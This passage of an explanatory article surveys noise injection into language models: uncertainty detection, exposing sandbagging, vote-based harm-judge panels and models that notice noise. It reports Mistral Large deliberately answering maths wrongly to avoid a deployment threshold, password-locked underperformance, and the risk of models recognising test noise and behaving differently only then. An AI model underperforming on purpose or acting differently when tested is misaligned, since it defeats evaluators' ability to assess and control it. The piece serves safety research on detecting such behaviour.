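| Llama 2 13B | 77.2 → 79.3 | 67.6 → 69.1 | 73.4 → 75.1 |

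Noise improved detection most on maths, by two to seven points, and least on trivia, where the gain for Phi-3-mini was practically zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that small disturbances accumulate over a chain of reasoning, while a trivia answer is too short for this to happen. Without noise, detection stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 still improved it.

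The noise barely improved the majority answer. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 24.1%, while its AUROC rose by 4.6 points. An operator who looked only at the majority answer would have missed most of the benefit. Even with the best result in the table, when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the right answer looks more doubtful about one time in six.

### Noise that reveals hidden ability

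Disagreement can also expose a model that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a model that hides them could pass as harmless. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that adding noise to the weights should lower an honest model's score but might raise a sandbagging model's, if it disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability.

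Across about 100 noise levels with five random seeds each, a model's best noisy score was 1.00 to 1.14 times its score without noise if it was trying its best, and 1.18 to 10.3 times if it was holding back (sandbagging). Most of the sandbagging models had instructions to answer wrongly, and two others had been fine-tuned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

The most realistic case was Mistral Large, which had instructions to do its best. While looking for the test, it found a developer's note saying that a high score in arithmetic would prevent its deployment. It then solved 66.6% of 30 maths problems, and in its written reasoning it often said that it was answering wrongly to stay below the threshold. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 without mentioning the note in their reasoning.

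The largest ratios overstate how much ability the noise recovered. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the original score was below 10%, and random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25%. Noise that only scrambled deliberately wrong answers would therefore have more than doubled the score. The gains on maths problems without answer options are better evidence, because guessing hardly ever solves those.

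Tice and colleagues looked for the best noisy copy because only some draws of noise disrupt the deliberate underperformance. A majority vote could have hidden this effect. If two copies in ten recover the hidden ability and the other eight give the same deliberately wrong answer, the vote returns the wrong answer and discards the other two answers, which are the evidence the tester needs.

A later test makes the method look less dependable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform, and a second team tried to identify which. The first team trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's outputs, which made them harder to detect than models that followed instructions to do badly. The second team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train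 the models.

Taylor and colleagues tested noise after the game, when they already knew the answers. They list it among the methods that showed promise, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not reliably indicate sandbagging. They found no strong evidence that noise would have let the second team win. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it also sometimes improved honest ones.

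### Vote counts as levels of risk

An operator who keeps the vote count has more than two ways to respond to doubt. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used three small language models to judge whether a response was harmful. It tested all 20 possible trios from a pool of six judges, on responses from five models to 5,000 prompts. A much larger model supplied the reference labels.

The more judges objected to a response, the more likely it was to be harmful, with the largest increase between one objection and two. The paper suggests letting a response through if no judge objects, logging it after one objection, sending it to a stronger reviewer after two, and applying the strictest measures after three.

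The same scheme would suit a panel of perturbed copies. With the five copies from the first example, the operator could answer when all five comply, refuse when most refuse, and send the rest to a stronger check. The panel would answer 77% of harmless prompts at once, send 22.5% for checking and refuse 0.1%. Of the harmful prompts that 20% of copies comply with, 0.03% would get an immediate answer and 5.8% would go to the check. Most of the harmless prompts that a strict veto would refuse would go to the stronger check instead, which adds computation and delay.

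HeteroGuard's results also show how often a majority vote can miss harmful responses. The table gives the median over the 20 trios and the result for a panel that used one Llama 3.1 judge three times with ordinary sampling. A response counts as flagged if at least two judges object.

| Model that wrote the responses | Harmful responses flagged, different judges | Harmless responses flagged, different judges | Harmful responses flagged, same judge | Harmless responses flagged, same judge |
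|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 43.6% | 3.5% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 41.4% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.5% | 10.8% | 37.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.2% | 12.9% | 36.6% | 4.8% |

On four of the five models, the typical mixed panel missed more than half of the harmful responses. For GLM-4 9B, about one in 20 responses that passed was harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the system for sorting responses by risk, but not for certifying any as safe.

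The comparison is only limited evidence about the effect of diversity. The mixed panels raised fewer false alarms on the first three models and caught more harm on the last two, but they did not do better on both measures for any model. Part of the difference must also come from the particular judges, since the repeated panel used only Llama 3.1. A fairer comparison would test a repeated panel of each of the six judges.

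### Models that recognise the noise

All these uses of noise assume that a perturbed model behaves like the original apart from the disturbance. That assumption could fail if the model can detect the disturbance. In a 2026 study, Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the activations for a single sentence and asked each of eight models whether anyone had done so. Without noise, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest Gaussian noise that left simple comprehension intact, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time.

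Even with the noise, the models nearly always said no when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise did not simply make them agree with everything. Two Qwen models could tell Gaussian noise from dropout to some extent without examples, and most of the others improved at this after seeing a few.

Fornasiere and colleagues are mainly concerned that a model could recognise dropout as a sign of training, and behave well then but differently afterwards. The same reasoning applies to sandbagging tests that add noise. A model that took the noise as a sign of a test could keep underperforming, or refuse harmful requests only while the noise was present. The noisy copies would then be a misleading guide to the original.

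No experiment has yet shown a model noticing noise unprompted and acting on it. The models in the study were asked directly about the noise, and they could compare the noisy sentence with the rest of the prompt, which had no noise. Noise on the weights, as in the sandbagging tests, affects every token, so it leaves no noise-free text for comparison. The risk that a model will treat noise as a sign of a test is greatest when testers use noise and the deployed system does not. A deployed voting system that adds noise to every query would be less exposed to this risk, because noise would no longer distinguish tests from ordinary use.

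### When agreement is false comfort

Entropy is also zero when all the copies make the same mistake. In one example from HeteroGuard, a user asked for a story in which a girl fights and humiliates a sexist boy, and the reference model labelled the result harmful. All three runs of Llama 3.1 in the repeated panel called it safe, so the vote count put it in the lowest risk level. In a mixed panel, Llama 3.1 again called it safe, but the other two judges flagged it.

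An operator can measure how well agreement predicts correctness by running the panel on questions with known answers. Suppose 5% of majority answers are wrong, and the copies are unanimous on 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A unanimous answer is then wrong 2.3% of the time, about half the overall error rate. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, but two fifths of all the errors are still among the unanimous answers, which look most certain.

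Agreement among the copies is less reliable against an attacker, who will look for prompts on which every copy complies. The operator would need a check that does not depend on the copies, such as a human reviewer or another developer's safety filter, and would have to apply it to some unanimous answers as well as the disputed ones.
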